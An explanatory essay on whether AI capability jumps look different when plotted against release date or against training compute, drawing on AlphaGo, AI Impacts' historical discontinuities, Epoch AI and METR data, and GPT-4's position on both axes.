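# Calendar Time or Compute: Which Axis Shows Whether AI Capability Jumped

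## Jumps, trends and the kinds of compute

In January 2016 Google DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had won all five formal games against Fan Hui, three times European champion at the board game Go. The president of the British Go Association called the victory a "large, sudden jump in strength". That March, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage compared the result with the hardware used. The largest version ran on 280 graphics processors and 1,920 ordinary processors, more than any earlier Go program on record, while a version with one graphics processor would have rated only slightly above the best existing programs. AlphaGo's strength was a jump when measured against calendar time, but much less clearly so once hardware is taken into account.

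Most graphs of AI progress plot a measure of capability against release date, which makes the horizontal axis a calendar axis. Others plot it against compute, the amount of computation used to train or run a system. A discontinuity, or jump, is a result well above what the earlier trend predicted at that point on the horizontal axis. The prediction depends on which axis is used, so the same model can be a jump on one graph and fit the trend on another.

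### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, spent several years looking for jumps in the history of other technologies. It did this because advanced AI that arrived in a large jump would arguably be more likely to come sooner than predicted, surprise people and shift power. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) defines a discontinuity by how many years early a result came.

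The calculation is simple. At each data point the researchers look at the earlier points, decide whether these grew linearly or exponentially, and take the average rate. They work out how many years of progress at that rate the new point contains, then subtract the years that really passed:

jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ yearly rate − years elapsed

In their example, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by two units a year, and is now at 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years. For an exponential trend, the calculation uses the logarithms of the values. Treating the same history as growth of a third of a percent a year (two units on 600) would give a jump of about 81 years. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a century of stagnation followed by a century's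 worth of progress all at once counts as a jump of zero years.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of ten years or more substantial and one of a hundred years or more large. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* counts a discontinuity as "robust" only if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. This judgement matters because the size of a discontinuity can depend on the curve fitted to the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* came about 400 years early if ship sizes grew exponentially, but 11 or 13 years early if they followed a hyperbola, which fits the Royal Navy's ships better.

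The investigation covered 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to superconductors. Twenty of the trends contained at least one substantial discontinuity, and the researchers traced the 88 discontinuities they found to 63 events. Ten events produced a robust jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. One of these was the first nuclear weapons, which raised the energy per weight of explosive by as much as roughly 7,000 years of earlier progress. AI Impacts picked trends it thought likely to contain jumps, so it treats these frequencies as a loose upper bound.

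Neither of the two AI cases in the set showed a large jump. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the present wave of deep learning, was less than ten years ahead of its trend, though that trend consisted of only two years of competition results. For computer chess, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found one jump of four years and none of ten or more.

All these figures are in years, so calendar time is part of the definition. They don't show whether the atomic bomb was an ordinary advance for the money spent on it. But the same arithmetic works on other axes. Dividing a jump by the gain per tenfold increase in compute, instead of the gain per year, gives its size in tenfold increases in compute.

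### Training compute and inference compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A job's total FLOP measures how much computation it took, unlike FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models, puts the training of OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 3 followed by 23 zeros. The largest training run in Epoch AI's list of key findings is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

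Training compute varies too widely between models to show clearly on an ordinary axis. If Grok 4 were at the end of an ordinary axis one metre long, GPT-3 would be less than a millimetre from zero, and every earlier model would be too close to zero to distinguish. A logarithmic axis gives the same distance to every multiplication by ten, which is called an order of magnitude. GPT-3 and Grok 4 are about 3.2 orders of magnitude apart. When the vertical axis is logarithmic, a straight line means exponential growth, as Poleg explains beside his chart of training compute over time. Steps that look equal on a logarithmic axis can represent very different amounts of computation. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP takes a hundred times as much additional computation as going from 10^23 to 10^24.

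Training compute is all the computation used to produce a model. It includes pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, and any later reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and learns from reward. Inference compute is what the finished model uses when it answers. A model is trained once but uses inference compute for every question, and in 2018 OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* attributed most neural-network computation to inference. The hardware in Brundage's comparison was also used for inference, to choose AlphaGo's moves. With more of it, the program's Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) rose from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, from amateur to professional level. A third quantity, effective compute, is physical compute multiplied by the estimated gain from better algorithms.

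Developers often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders estimate it. One method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% of it for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The other method multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. The factor is six because each token requires about two operations per parameter in the forward pass through the network and about four in the backward pass, which computes the corrections. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP and matches Epoch AI's figure.

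The second method works poorly for reinforcement learning, where most of the compute may go to generating training data. AlphaGo's successors, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, used most of their compute on simulated games. Epoch AI leaves both out of its trend for the largest models. Including these two programs lowers the growth rate after 2018 from 4.2 times a year to 3.3.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, has the newest figure for language models. It estimates that training compute at the frontier has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which means it doubles every 5.2 months, or grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. The 90% interval is four to six times a year, which compounds to between 64-fold and 216-fold over three years. For a wider set of models, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010, most of it from higher spending. The recent components fit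 that account. Training costs grow about 3.5 times a year and chip performance per dollar about 1.5 times, which multiply to about five.

As long as this growth holds, a year on the calendar axis is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude on the compute axis for any model that follows the trend. GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, was close to the trend. The axes give different results for models that used far more or far less compute than was usual at their date, and for all models if the growth rate changes, which may happen soon. Frontier training runs have been lengthening by a factor of about 1.4 a year, according to Epoch AI, which expects them to reach about nine months by around 2027. Runs longer than that don't make economic sense, so developers would then have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

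### Two measures of capability

Single benchmarks, fixed sets of test problems, make poor rulers for long trends, because models go from failing almost everything on them to solving almost everything within a few years or even months. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the approach on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and look for the values at which

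expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

best matches the recorded scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit uses benchmark results and nothing else; Epoch AI's *Methodology* rules out any assumption about release date or compute, so the index favours neither axis in advance. It has weaknesses all the same. Epoch AI's *FAQ* concedes that developers can tune their models to the benchmarks, and that a model's score can shift when new results from other models enter the fit.

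The 50% time horizon comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has the AI attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as how long an AI can work alone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks (2025)*, which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024.

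The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and when Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. The ECI frontier now rises by 14 points a year, which would mean a doubling about every four months if that ratio still holds. At this rate, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. That puts AI Impacts' thresholds out of reach, so jumps between AI models have to be measured in months of progress.

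Month-to-month progress is hard to measure with the time horizon. In a note on the metric's limits, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparisons between models are somewhat tighter, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but METR still thought it made little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. (With a doubling every four months, 20% is about one month of progress.) The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model that crosses the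 easy stretch can seem to jump after a modest improvement.

METR ran short of long tasks. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but still came to regard measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam raises a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter pieces of real research work than benchmark horizons suggest. If he is right, a jump in the horizon does not necessarily mean an equally large jump in useful work.

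### A step or a steeper slope

A model that lands above the trend may be a one-off step, after which progress continues at the old rate from a higher starting point, or it may be the first point on a steeper line. The two cases look identical on the day of release and diverge later. If the frontier rises 14 points a year, a new model 7 points above it is half a year early. After a one-off step, next year's model will also be half a year early. If the yearly rate has doubled to 28 points, next year's model will be a year and a half early, and the lead will keep growing.

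AI Impacts uses a rule of thumb to decide when a jump has started a new trend. After one discontinuity it keeps the old rate as its best guess, and it starts a new trend only after two in a row. Its historical cases include both jumps and changes in the rate of progress. In 1987 the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 raised the record temperature by 140 years' worth of progress, and the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. Land speed records went from gaining 1.8 miles per hour a year to gaining 164 at about the time jet-propelled cars arrived, but no single record was as much as ten years ahead of a linear trend across all the records.

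For AI, the slope of the trend is easier to establish than a single jump. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that the check did not test.

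The ECI's slope changed when OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. These models learn through reinforcement learning to write out long intermediate steps before they answer. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has since gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning.

A second change is disputed. METR investigated Anthropic's internal research and reported on 5 November 2026 that since October 2025 the company's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's own version of the index. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that one could argue from the public models alone for a single step at Mythos, a Claude model of 2026, with the old rate before and after it, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. Those models supply only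 a few data points, all from one company and on an index it maintains itself, but a lasting acceleration fits them better than a single step. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If training compute kept growing at its former rate, each tenfold increase has recently come with nearly twice as many index points as before, so the trend has also steepened when plotted against training compute.

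## How changing the axis creates or removes a jump

Later models tend to be better because their developers have more compute and better methods, not because of the date itself. A graph of capability against release date therefore combines how capability depends on compute with how compute grows from year to year.

### From compute to dates

Suppose that, with the method unchanged, each tenfold increase in training compute adds a certain number of points to a capability score, and that the compute of leading models grows by a certain number of orders of magnitude a year. Then

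points per year = points per order of magnitude × orders of magnitude per year

By the chain rule, the rate at which capability rises over time is the rate at which it rises with compute multiplied by the rate at which compute grows over time. A model can land above the calendar trend in two ways. Its developer can suddenly spend more on compute, which moves the model further along the same curve of capability against compute, or change the method so that the score rises at the same compute, which shifts the curve.

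In an invented series of models, each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to the score, and compute grows by a factor of 4.5 each year. The base-10 logarithm of 4.5 is 0.653, so compute grows by 0.653 orders of magnitude a year and the score rises by about 6.5 points.

Six months after the latest model, a developer releases one that uses the same method and 30 times as much compute. The base-10 logarithm of 30 is 1.48, so at 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, the score rises by 14.8 points. On the calendar trend of 6.5 points a year, that is about 2.3 years of progress in half a year, so the model is about 1.8 years early. On the compute axis, the model is exactly on trend because 14.8 points is the expected gain from 30 times the compute.

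Suppose instead that the next release comes after a year, uses no more compute than the latest model, and gains 6.5 points through a better method. It is on trend by date but well ahead by compute, because the old method would have needed 4.5 times as much compute to reach the same score.

The table adds the two remaining combinations, with compute and gains relative to the latest model.

| | On trend by compute | Above trend by compute |
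|---|---|---|
| **On trend by date** | One year later, 4.5 times the compute, 6.5 points more | One year later, the same compute, 6.5 points more (4.5 times ahead by compute) |
| **Above trend by date** | Six months later, 30 times the compute, 14.8 points more (1.8 years early) | Six months later, 2.1 times the compute, 14.8 points more (1.8 years early and 14 times ahead by compute) |

In the bottom right-hand case, the developer uses only the compute that the usual growth predicts for six months, and the whole lead comes from the method. A model can also be on trend by date but below trend by compute. If a release a year later used 30 times the compute and gained only 6.5 points, it would be on trend by date, but 4.5 times the compute would have been enough for the same score.

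The two measurements are linked by a simple formula. With both leads expressed in orders of magnitude,

years early = (lead on the compute axis + compute above schedule) ÷ yearly growth of compute

For the release with 30 times the compute, the lead on the compute axis is zero. The developer increased compute by 1.48 orders of magnitude in six months, 1.15 more than the 0.33 on the schedule. Dividing that excess by 0.653 orders of magnitude per year gives the 1.8 years by which the model was early. If the developer had reached the same score with 10 times the compute, the model would still be 1.8 years early, but by the same formula about 1.0 years would come from extra compute and about 0.7 from the better method.

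The same increase in compute produces a bigger jump on the calendar axis when compute is growing slowly, because the formula divides by compute's growth rate. OpenAI found that the compute used in prominent training runs doubled about every two years between 1959 and 2012, then grew roughly tenfold a year from 2012 to 2018. Suppose a model is released six months after its predecessor and uses 30 times the compute. It would be one year early at the faster growth rate and more than nine years early at the slower one, which is close to the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

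A trend line through successive leading models on a compute axis also reflects the better methods that arrived while compute was growing. Suppose that, of the 10 points gained per tenfold increase in compute, 7 come from compute itself and 3 from improving methods. A developer who uses 30 times the compute after six months gets the full benefit of the compute but only six months of improvement in methods. The gain is then 11.3 points instead of 14.8, which puts the model 1.2 years ahead of trend by date but 3.5 points below trend by compute. A sudden increase in compute can therefore put a model below trend on a compute axis even when the extra compute has had its full effect.

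### AlphaGo on less hardware

AlphaGo is a good test of this reasoning because DeepMind ran it on very different amounts of hardware. The smallest version that Brundage found in DeepMind's results used 48 CPUs and one GPU. The largest used 40 times as many CPUs and 280 times as many GPUs. The extra hardware alone added more than 800 Elo points. A 400-point gap means odds of ten to one in favour of the stronger player, so an 800-point gap means odds of a hundred to one.

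That gain is movement along a curve. Averaged over the whole range of hardware, a tenfold increase in graphics processors added about 330 points, and a tenfold increase in ordinary processors about 500. The figures differ because the two types of processor did not increase by the same factor. A proper compute axis would need to count the operations that both performed. Extra hardware may also have added less at the top of the range, which an average would not show.

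AlphaGo looked far ahead of its rivals in a comparison that used a middle-sized version, with 48 CPUs and eight GPUs. The smallest version would barely have beaten the existing programs Crazy Stone and Zen. Crazy Stone ran on slightly fewer CPUs and no GPUs. Most of AlphaGo's lead over these two programs therefore disappears when the hardware is roughly equal.

The rivals were also improving quickly. In January 2016 Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen, briefly reached 7 dan on the KGS Go server, reportedly because its developers had added neural networks. Facebook's darkfmcts3 had climbed two or three ranks in a few months to a solid 5 dan. DeepMind's comparison included neither version. Brundage thought the smallest AlphaGo might be no stronger than the newest Zen.

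He still expected that AlphaGo had made some gain at equal hardware, but he couldn't say how much. The most direct test would have been to run AlphaGo and darkfmcts3 on the same machines, but the two programs used different mixes of processors, and darkfmcts3 had gone offline. Another would have been to run Crazy Stone or Zen19X on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's. DeepMind's results gave some evidence that AlphaGo's method was better. AlphaGo was stronger with its new neural networks than without them, and it beat all existing programs even without Monte Carlo tree search, the technique those programs used to explore many possible continuations.

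Other inputs besides hardware had also changed. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on a large collection of human games from the KGS server, and Brundage had not checked what data the other programs used. Between 15 and 20 people worked on AlphaGo, compared with one or two on Facebook's program. He thinks a fair judgement of the advance has to account for data and effort as well as hardware, so a complete comparison would need more than one input axis.

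Even when progress is plotted by date, the size of AlphaGo's jump depends on which forecast is the baseline. Rémi Coulom, who designed Crazy Stone, was among the experts who thought a victory like AlphaGo's was at least a decade away. But in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play within four years, which Brundage counted as one year off. Progress then slowed for a time, and Brundage allowed that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the reported trend. He left open whether it was ahead of a trend adjusted for hardware, data and effort.

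By a rough calculation, a sudden increase in hardware could account for a gap of about a decade. Brundage found no other Go program running on more than about 36 ordinary processors, so AlphaGo's 1,920 were a 53-fold increase. If we assume that the hardware behind Go programs doubled every two years, that increase would have taken about 11 years, or longer if graphics processors were included. An expert who expected the method and the hardware to keep improving at the usual pace could reasonably have expected a long wait.

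Brundage also used the hardware curve to forecast AlphaGo's strength in its coming match against Lee Sedol. DeepMind had measured the ratings with two seconds of computation per move. Brundage extended the trend to about five minutes per move, which was closer to match conditions, and got a rating of around 3,500, similar to Lee's. AlphaGo won the match four games to one, but the result does not isolate the effect of extra computation, because DeepMind had also been improving the program's algorithms.

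AI Impacts' set of historical cases includes chess but not Go. *Discontinuous Progress*, a separate investigation of jumps in technology, quotes a call to check whether recent Go programs were a discontinuity in Elo rating "adjusted for hardware". For AlphaGo, this check would mean running it and its rivals on matched hardware, a comparison Brundage could not make.

### Jumps in investment

If a sudden increase in spending can produce a jump in AI, it may also have produced some of the jumps in older technologies. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, estimates how often technologies progress in jumps. In a discussion of the post, one participant used AlphaGo to argue that when developers get better results by putting more resources into a predicted scaling law (a fitted curve relating a model's error to its compute, size or data), any discontinuity is in the investment,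 not the technology. Another replied that several of AI Impacts' discontinuities had also come from jumps in investment, but was writing from memory and named no cases.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events behind AI Impacts' largest robust jumps and suggests causes for most of them, so we can check the claim against them. Nuclear weapons fit it best. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. But Grace lists three other possible causes. Fission was a newly discovered source of energy. A chain reaction needs a critical mass, so there was no small version to build first. And by the time physicists understood that a fission bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort. The spending probably made the bomb arrive sooner, but no amount of money would have produced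 the same jump with chemical explosives.

The *Great Eastern* is closer to a pure jump in investment. The steamship seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and as far as Grace can tell, it was built because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea. It ran at a loss for years, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger one. Construction methods were also changing, though, and *Discontinuous Progress* places the ship at the transition from wooden to metal hulls. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, may be another jump in investment. It fired shells about 25 miles high, when the previous record was around one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building, because it was inaccurate and carried a small payload.

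Investment explains less about the transatlantic telegraph. Cyrus West Field put his own money into the cables and kept raising more after failures, and lack of support caused most of the eight-year delay between the first working cable, in 1858, and the second. Grace thinks his efforts may have brought the telegraph forward by years but barely changed the size of the jump, since any working cable would have been far faster than a ship for a short message.

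In the other cases, investment explains at most a small part of the jump. The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 came from a newly discovered family of materials. The George Washington Bridge crossed an unusually valuable stretch of water, but its designers also had a new theory of bridge design. The first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile both came when an already fast technology became able to cross the ocean, though the *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the flight. Grace suggests no cause for the Pyramid of Djoser's jump beyond the start of a period of faster growth.

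The claim about investment is therefore partly right. Spending, or a new willingness to pay, plausibly accounts for much of the jump in two of the ten events, the *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun, and it contributed to the atomic bomb. None of these cases has a spending record to plot the results against, so nobody can show that any of them was on trend for the amount spent. Grace leaves open whether jumps come more from new insights or from increased effort of a known kind.

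Some of Grace's summary figures suggest that investment matters most for product features. These are desirable traits that are not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. When few people are trying to break a record, one rich enthusiast can break it by a wide margin. AI developers, by contrast, already compete to spend more on training, which leaves less room for a single buyer to surprise everyone.

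The participant who wanted to separate the two kinds of jump made a similar argument with numbers. A large AI project cost about $100 million at the time of the discussion, and a secret American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project might cost about $1 trillion, or 10,000 times as much. That would be a jump of slightly under four years at the growth rate OpenAI had measured, which is too small to count as substantial by AI Impacts' definition. It would be a jump of nearly six years at the present rate of about fivefold a year, and of more than 26 years at the rate before 2012. These figures assume that compute rises in proportion to cost. The same increase in spending would therefore have made a historic discontinuity in the 1990s but would make a much smaller one today.

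Heavy spending can also produce a steeper slope instead of a single step. The LessWrong post classes radar as a big discontinuity because it progressed rapidly during the Second World War. The post attributes that progress to massive state funding of parallel efforts. Each version was somewhat better than the last. The same series might have looked ordinary if plotted against money spent.

A different participant thought the question of continuity almost useless for judging the risks of AI. With enough hindsight and enough variables to choose from, a researcher can make nearly any development look continuous, even if it surprised the people it affected. This is a fair warning about axes chosen after the event. Compute is easier to defend than most axes, because developers decide how much to use before they see the result and can vary it while holding the method fixed, as DeepMind did with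 AlphaGo. But the compute axis doesn't show whether other people expected a result. If a developer's spending was secret or unexpected, a result that was on trend by compute could still have surprised everyone else.

### Stretching the vertical axis

So far we have assumed that a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale, but this isn't guaranteed for any existing measure of general AI capability. Scores rank models, but the ranking doesn't show that the step from 100 to 110 is as large as the step from 110 to 120. If the size of these steps is a matter of convention, the size of a jump may be too.

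The same gain in capability can raise a benchmark score by a lot or a little, depending on the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues use an S-shaped curve to link capability to benchmark scores. If the slope is 0.1 per point, a model 5 points below a benchmark's difficulty scores 38%, and a gain of 14.8 points takes it to 73%, a rise of 35 percentage points. On an easier benchmark, a model that starts 20 points above the difficulty scores 88%, and the same gain takes it to 97%, a rise of 9 percentage points.

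METR's time horizon has the opposite problem. The estimate is 110 minutes for o3 and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. If capability is measured in minutes, the 179-minute increase between these two models is larger than all the progress in AI up to o3. But the same increase is about 1.4 doublings, and the horizon had already doubled many times before o3.

Such a change of scale alters the measured jump for the invented models. Suppose scores on a second scale double with every 10 points on the first, and the latest model scores 1. The models released one and two years before it then score 0.64 and 0.40, and the new model with 30 times the compute scores 2.78. A straight line through the earlier models rises by about 0.3 a year, so the new model appears 5.5 years early instead of 1.8. By compute, it appears more than 200 times ahead, although it was exactly on trend on the first scale.

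The mistake is detectable in this case because the earlier points already curve upwards on the second scale. AI Impacts' method would treat them as an exponential trend and take logarithms, which restores the original answer on both axes. Choosing between a linear and an exponential trend is in effect choosing a vertical scale. The different results for the *Great Eastern* show that the answer can depend heavily on this choice when the history allows more than one trend.

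A model that sets a record by a wide margin enters a part of the scale that no earlier model has reached, so even a long and regular history of scores cannot show how the scale should be spaced there. Compressing the range between 100 and 114.8 could put the new model exactly on the calendar trend without moving any of the older ones. The size of a jump in points therefore depends on an assumption about the scale, as does any claim that one jump was twice as large as another.

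Distances along the horizontal axis are more robust. At the usual growth rate, developers would take about 2.3 years to reach 30 times the compute of the latest model. If the method stays the same, the model they train then will get the same score as the one released after six months. That earlier model is therefore 1.8 years ahead on any scoring scale that keeps the models in the same order. The calculation doesn't use the figure of 10 points per tenfold increase, but it does assume that compute would have kept growing at the usual rate.

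Part of the conclusion that the method changed also holds when the scale is stretched. If a new model beats an old one with the same compute, stretching the scale cannot reverse their order, so something other than the amount of compute has improved. The size of the improvement is independent of the scale only if someone measures it directly, by giving the old method more compute until it matches the new score. In the invented example, someone would train a model by the old method with 4.5 times the compute and check that the scores agree. Otherwise, the factor of 4.5 comes from extending a line, and a different scale could change it.

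The case above trend on both axes is the hardest to measure on the day of release, because no model trained by the old method has scored as high. Its lead of 1.8 years and its 14-fold lead by compute are therefore both extrapolations. Anyone can check the lead in years later by seeing when ordinary models catch up, but checking the compute lead requires a developer willing to pay for a large training run with an outdated method.

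Brundage's main finding about AlphaGo passes this test because it concerns the order of programs on roughly similar hardware. A given gap in Elo also corresponds to definite odds of winning, though not to a definite difference in understanding of the game. Human ranks are a less even scale. Brundage suggested that human players may span a fairly small part of the range of possible skill. He thought the same algorithms, run on hardware from ten or twenty years later, might have gone from amateur to superhuman play in one leap. On an axis marked in human ranks, the same gain from hardware can look modest or enormous depending on where it falls.

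Replacing the measure can do more than stretching it, because a different measure can change the order of the results. By speed across the Atlantic, the first non-stop flight in 1919 was 351 years early, according to AI Impacts. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but none of that progress appeared in the record of Atlantic crossings until one had the range to cross. By airspeed, the 1919 flight was not a discontinuity, and the only one of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976 came in 1956. Grace points out that someone watching the separate trends for rockets and aircraft could have foreseen the similar leap that came with the first intercontinental missile in 1957.

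## GPT-4 against calendar time and against training compute

DeepMind published the number of processors behind each version of AlphaGo, so Brundage could compare the program with itself on different hardware. OpenAI released no such figures for GPT-4, the language model it launched on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety, so outsiders have to estimate where GPT-4 belongs on a compute axis.

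### The compute behind GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Epoch AI lists GPT-3's training compute as 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is reliable because OpenAI published the details of the training. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. GPT-4 therefore used about 68 times as much training compute as GPT-3, or between 26 and 142 times as much at the ends of the interval.

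Epoch AI derived the estimate from second-hand reports about OpenAI's hardware and the length of the run, and it is inconsistent about how uncertain the result is. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database, uses GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" entry, which could be wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction. GPT-4 could then have used anything from 2 to 2,100 times GPT-3's compute, a range so wide that it could hardly be placed on the compute axis. The narrower interval probably deserves more weight, because it comes from a calculation for GPT-4 itself, while the "Speculative" label covers a whole class of models.

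Epoch AI also records a claim by another developer, Inflection, that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which allows a rough check. Inflection had announced 10^25 FLOP for the model's predecessor. If Inflection-2.5 used at least as much, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That lower bound is well inside the narrower interval, though Inflection may also have been relying on an outside estimate of GPT-4's compute.

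GPT-3.5, the model between them, is harder to place because OpenAI has not disclosed its training compute, and Epoch AI leaves it blank in the table that lists the other two figures. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the usual increase in training compute at about 100-fold for each whole-numbered GPT, with GPT-5 as the exception. If GPT-3.5 was halfway between GPT-3 and GPT-4 on a logarithmic axis, it used about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, an eighth of GPT-4's compute. This is only an interpolation, and the true figure could be much higher or lower.

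| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | 50% time horizon | ECI, extended to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 9 seconds (4 to 15) | none |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | undisclosed | 36 seconds (14 to 59) | 118.6 (104.3 to 122.2) |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 (0.8 to 4.4 × 10^25) | 5.4 minutes (2.5 to 9.7) | 125.8 (114.6 to 132.7) |

GPT-4 came 2.8 years after GPT-3. Training compute grew 68-fold over that time, or about 4.5 times a year, slightly less than the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI finds at the frontier since 2020. So if GPT-4's capabilities arrived early, an unusually large training run doesn't explain why. Even if GPT-4 used 142 times GPT-3's compute, OpenAI would have been less than four months ahead of Epoch's trend, and any further lead would have to come from a better method.

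### Early or on time

Whether GPT-4 was a jump against calendar time depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Most people first used GPT-3.5 through ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. Four months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, around the 90th percentile of human candidates, while GPT-3.5 had scored 213, around the 10th. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. The best comparable result from another developer's language model was 70.7%.

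GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were uneven. Both models scored below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and they got the same mark for writing on the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. On the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, GPT-4 did slightly worse than GPT-3.5. When people compared the two models' answers to 5,214 user prompts without knowing which was which, they preferred GPT-4's on 70% of them. This is a clear improvement, but a less dramatic one than the rise in bar exam percentile.

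GPT-4 looks much more ordinary when measured from GPT-3. Epoch AI compared successive GPT generations by METR's time horizon and found a 36-fold gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and a 25-fold gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It considers both consistent with the long-run trend. The first gain took 33.5 months and the second about 29, so the horizon doubled every 6.5 months and then every 6.2, compared with about every seven months in METR's trend since 2019.

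Epoch AI used the horizon because models scored close to 100% on most of GPT-3's tests by the time GPT-5 came out. For its other comparisons, it chose prominent tests from each period that the older model did poorly on. That choice favours large gains in both periods, so those comparisons can't show whether either step was unusual.

GPT-4's agreement with METR's trend is also partly circular, because GPT-4 was one of the models METR fitted the trend to. AI Impacts' method bases the trend only on earlier points. In November 2019 GPT-2 had a horizon of 0.04 minutes, or about two seconds. GPT-3.5 reached 36 seconds. If we date GPT-3.5 to March 2022, as Epoch AI's index does, the horizon doubled every 7.2 months between the two models. GPT-4 added 3.2 doublings in the following year, which would have taken 23 months at the earlier rate, so it came about 11 months early.

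This figure ranges from 3 to 17 months across the interval for GPT-4's horizon, and the earlier horizons are uncertain too. METR measured a September 2023 version of GPT-3.5. If that version was better than the original, GPT-4's lead over the original was larger than measured.

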